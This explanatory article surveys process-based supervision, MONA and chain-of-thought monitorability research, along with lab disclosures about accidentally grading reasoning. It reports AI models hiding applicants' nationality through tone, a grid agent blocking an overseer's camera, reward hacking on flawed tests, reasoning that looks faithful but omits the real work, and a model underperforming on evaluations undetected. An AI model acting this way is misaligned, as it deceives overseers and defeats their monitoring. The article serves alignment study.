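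The other language-model experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

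With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary praised the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

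The monitor may have had little to do with the model hiding information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide them.

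In the remaining experiment, a simple grid game, the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the game. When the agent could plan far enough ahead, it learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single block and stopped. An experiment with an auction game was inconclusive because the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

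The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewrite by having a fixed model make the decision and checking the result. The tone of the rewrites again reflected the applicant's nationality, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

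MONA's central rule forbids marking a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method that does this, Math-Shepherd. If six of eight attempts from a step succeed, the step gets 0.75, so its mark comes entirely from outcomes. For agents that take actions instead of solving mathematics problems, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that researchers have to estimate the value of a single action from its eventual outcome. A developer can therefore use a process reward model and still break MONA's rule.

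### What advance approval leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. It could also mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

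Byrnes agrees that advance approval solves the narrow problem it addresses, in which an AI gets away with small attempts to gain power, is rewarded for them and gradually becomes bolder. But an AI could also learn the wrong goal without ever misbehaving in training, and act on it only when it has a real opportunity. Long periods of private thinking would give it practice in planning and in anticipating its overseers. Karnofsky considers this less likely than the problem that advance approval solves. Byrnes bases his argument on the expectation that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and he warns that his argument may not apply to language models.

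His stronger objection is the alignment tax, which he thinks could be so high that the AI achieves nothing significant. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. This could be the right question, but an overseer who has not followed the design could not tell it from a thousand similar but useless proposals. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may limit what an AI can achieve. They doubt that an AI trained with MONA could have found AlphaGo's move 37, a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder.

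They also prove that the AI can surpass its overseer. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards, the AI will do at least as well as the expert. But the proof assumes this estimate is accurate, and Byrnes's aeroplane example is a reason to doubt that an overseer could estimate the reward accurately. The size of the tax depends largely on how much overseers can learn about a project without redoing the work themselves.

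Byrnes knew of no human manager who supervises this way. Even a lazy or dishonest employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss or the reply to an email, whereas advance approval trains an AI only on how its next proposal looks. When he raised this in an online discussion, someone suggested the method might be more like checking solutions to a maths test, where the AI has to justify its answer. But that describes OpenAI's step marking. A maths teacher checks whether each line follows from the one before, and does not have to predict what will happen if the pupil acts on it.

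## Where an AI differs from a pupil

A maths teacher can nearly always do the homework she marks, but the people who mark an AI's work often couldn't have done it themselves. This will become more common as models improve.

### Markers who know less than the model

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave their markers a reference solution, even for grade-school maths problems, and asked them to find the first major mistake in the model's version. A major mistake could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers still discarded about 20% of the data, because some markers disagreed with others too often and some problems were ambiguous.

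Labeling OpenAI's competition problems took more expertise, and Lightman expected harder problems to need scarcer experts. The labels were already so expensive that the team "only got one go" at the full-size experiment.

Outside mathematics, in work such as chip layout, there may be no suitable experts. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. But for many tasks without such a measure, such as long-range policy, experts also disagree about what a good step looks like. The researchers accept that process feedback can compete with outcome feedback in general only if people come to understand more, whether through training, expert help or AI tools.

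But checking a solution can take much less knowledge than finding it. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 89 × 97. A marker can also set aside the answers it is unsure about. When Uesato and colleagues let one of their systems decline to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%, from 14.1% on the full set.

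A person or a model can write a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checking software needs no knowledge of the subject. It only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it can mark a proof that is too long or too hard for a human marker to follow.

People still have to check that the statement at the top means what mathematicians intended. This is fairly easy when a mathematician has written a short statement, but harder when a model writes the statement too. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate theorems from ordinary language into Lean and rewarded it whenever the result compiled. The model learned to write statements that compiled but did not match the meaning of the original theorem. An extreme case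 would be a "theorem" that true is true. To catch this, the researchers needed another language model to compare each translation with the original, and they note that no check is both easy to run and fully reliable.

Most work doesn't have even this much formal structure, so the marker has to be a person or another model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared many models as monitors of GPT-5 Thinking, and larger and more capable monitors generally did better. In a similar test on a smaller model, letting the monitor reason for longer helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. Reading the working therefore helps a limited marker if the working reflects what the model did.

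### Working that leaves out the thinking

Pupils also do sums in their heads and write down something tidier, but the gap between the actual reasoning and the written steps can be much larger with a language model. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside its network, in numbers that nobody reads, and that the written steps need not represent it. They thought this mattered most where a model might deceive.

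OpenAI tested what it calls monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness that describes how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and use three designs. Some make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the reasoning reveals that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and test whether a monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, using tasks where researchers can measure that misbehaviour directly.

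OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitoring their reasoning was much more effective than monitoring only their actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Results were very poor on one test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear. Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" helped, mainly because the models' reasoning about the question contained more information than their replies. Erlwanger discovered Benny's rules for decimals in much the same way, by asking him about work he had already done.

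The experiments by Anwar and colleagues show that a readable chain of thought can contain little of the reasoning needed for the answer. They trained small models on three tasks, each with a flaw that let a model earn the reward without doing the work. In the coding task, for example, the model saw two of the tests its program had to pass, while a third stayed hidden to catch programs written only for those two. In the mathematics task, the automatic check accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. After training, another model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contained).

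When only the result earned a reward, legibility was almost perfect on all three tasks, at 3.97 or higher. Coverage was 0.81 for coding, 2.13 for mathematics and 0.98 for the Lean translations. In mathematics, the model wrote genuine-looking reasoning with correct steps, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. A teacher would have given good marks for most of that working. The model did not learn this from bad marks, because nobody had graded its reasoning. However, the researchers had encouraged cheating with hints in the mathematics task and examples in the coding task, so the scores do not show how often a commercial model behaves this way.

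Newer models' reasoning has also become harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' limited control over their chains of thought as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall than Sol, and most of the worrying results came from tests that asked it to evade monitoring.

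In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests one reason for the trend. He writes that models are becoming much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. This leaves a marker with less to read. OpenAI had already found a partial remedy, which is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation and sometimes performs slightly worse.

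### Marks on rough work

A teacher hopes that marks will improve a pupil's understanding, but the pupil may just learn what the marker likes. A further danger with AI, described in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, is that penalizing a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. In some experiments, though, the reasoning stayed readable despite the pressure.

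OpenAI's practice changed as it came to rely on reading its models' reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding a chain of thought that people endorse would make AI safer. By 2026, Pachocki described a rule of "not supervising the reasoning process". He argues that a model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, so people can look for them there. He traces the policy to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good, but also to stop others from training their own models on it.

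Other laboratories share the concern. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says that readable reasoning is a unique opportunity for safety but may be fragile. Bowen Baker of OpenAI co-wrote both that paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

A developer can favour step marking for solutions and oppose it for scratch work, because the two policies concern different texts. OpenAI's 2023 generator wrote a step-by-step solution that served as both its working and its answer. A modern reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a "private space" where the model can think without punishment. A school can likewise mark the solution a pupil hands in and leave the rough paper unmarked. DeepSeek does something similar when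 it trains a model on the quality of its finished proofs.

This does not fully reconcile OpenAI's two positions. Lightman and colleagues hoped that grading each step would make the model's reasoning safer, but grading a finished solution cannot ensure this if the model did its actual reasoning outside that solution.

The boundary is also hard to maintain. Pachocki points out that models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and writing to people or other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. Even when no grader reads the chain of thought, training on the answer can change it.

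### When graders read the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule. During part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models grading their work could also see the chains of thought of the models being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI also investigated GPT-5.4 Instant. The company found the error after it built a system to detect this kind of grading and ran it on past training.

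OpenAI shared a draft with the AI safety group Redwood Research, whose public assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes two main tests. OpenAI checked whether graders gave different rewards when they could see the reasoning, and found no clear effect. It also tracked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

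In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning during training. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. That is 15 trajectories in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model might stop mentioning the desire while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the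 training had suppressed such evidence.

The comparison of graders could not rule this out. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, and that would hide an effect of 1%. OpenAI also keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether such a small share of the training could matter.

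Anthropic had made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

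Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples have a fault, the chance that 100 of them include at least one is

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%,

though the person reading them would have to know what to look for. For a fault in 0.01% of examples, the chance is only about 1%. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's disclosure came later.

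Accidentally showing graders a model's reasoning may not be the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because they don't separate thinking from output very sharply, and sometimes think in the output, where graders are supposed to look. Redwood adds in its review of OpenAI that new models often learn from the outputs of older ones and may inherit their habits. The rough work may therefore become less informative even if graders never see it.

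### The case for training on reasoning

Some researchers think that a complete ban on training a model's reasoning goes too far. They argue that all alignment training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that a model's reasoning can provide useful evidence of what it is learning. Parents rarely stop correcting a child to find out how the child would behave uncorrected. Critics reply that developers need at least one test they never train on, much as a teacher learns little from an exam the class has already practised. OpenAI has itself made exceptions, such as deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules.

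Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that does not judge whether the reasoning is good. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question, and the reward measures how much more likely its answer is after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from a typical attempt:

log P(answer | own reasoning) − log [average of P(answer | reasoning) over all 16 attempts].

Suppose there are four attempts instead of 16, and one attempt's answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before scaling is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. A teacher using this method would cover up the answers and check only whether each piece of working points to the answer that came with it.

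The researchers tested this while also rewarding the model for convincing a monitor that it was not cheating. The table gives the coverage scores at the end of training.

| What earned a reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Result and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Result, monitor's approval and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

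With the new reward, the model gradually stopped cheating in the coding task and never started in mathematics. In the Lean task, it cheated less but did not stop. The coverage scores are not fully reliable, because reasoning can look complete and still mislead. Rewarding the monitor's approval raised coverage in mathematics from 2.13 to 3.27, even though the monitor became worse at spotting cheats.

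Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning must carry some information about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not enough, because the information may have nothing to do with the misbehaviour. A model rewarded for reasoning that makes its answer predictable could also try to earn the reward by copying the answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model that the evaluator rewarded such reasoning, the share of its chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Although they found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases and consider it hard to game, the copying looks a lot like a pupil writing for the marker.

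Their October follow-up uses the reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) focus on the least informative chains of thought and penalize the model when a given chain starts to lead to different outputs. The penalty discourages the model from giving its words a new private meaning.

They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly. After this training, its monitorability score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra stage recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less of the loss on less similar tests, with a low of 24% on competition mathematics.

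They also started from a small coding model that cheated in 86.3% of its answers and hid it from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheats. After the extra stage, the model cheated in 26.6% of its answers and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cheats, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of answers to about 17%.
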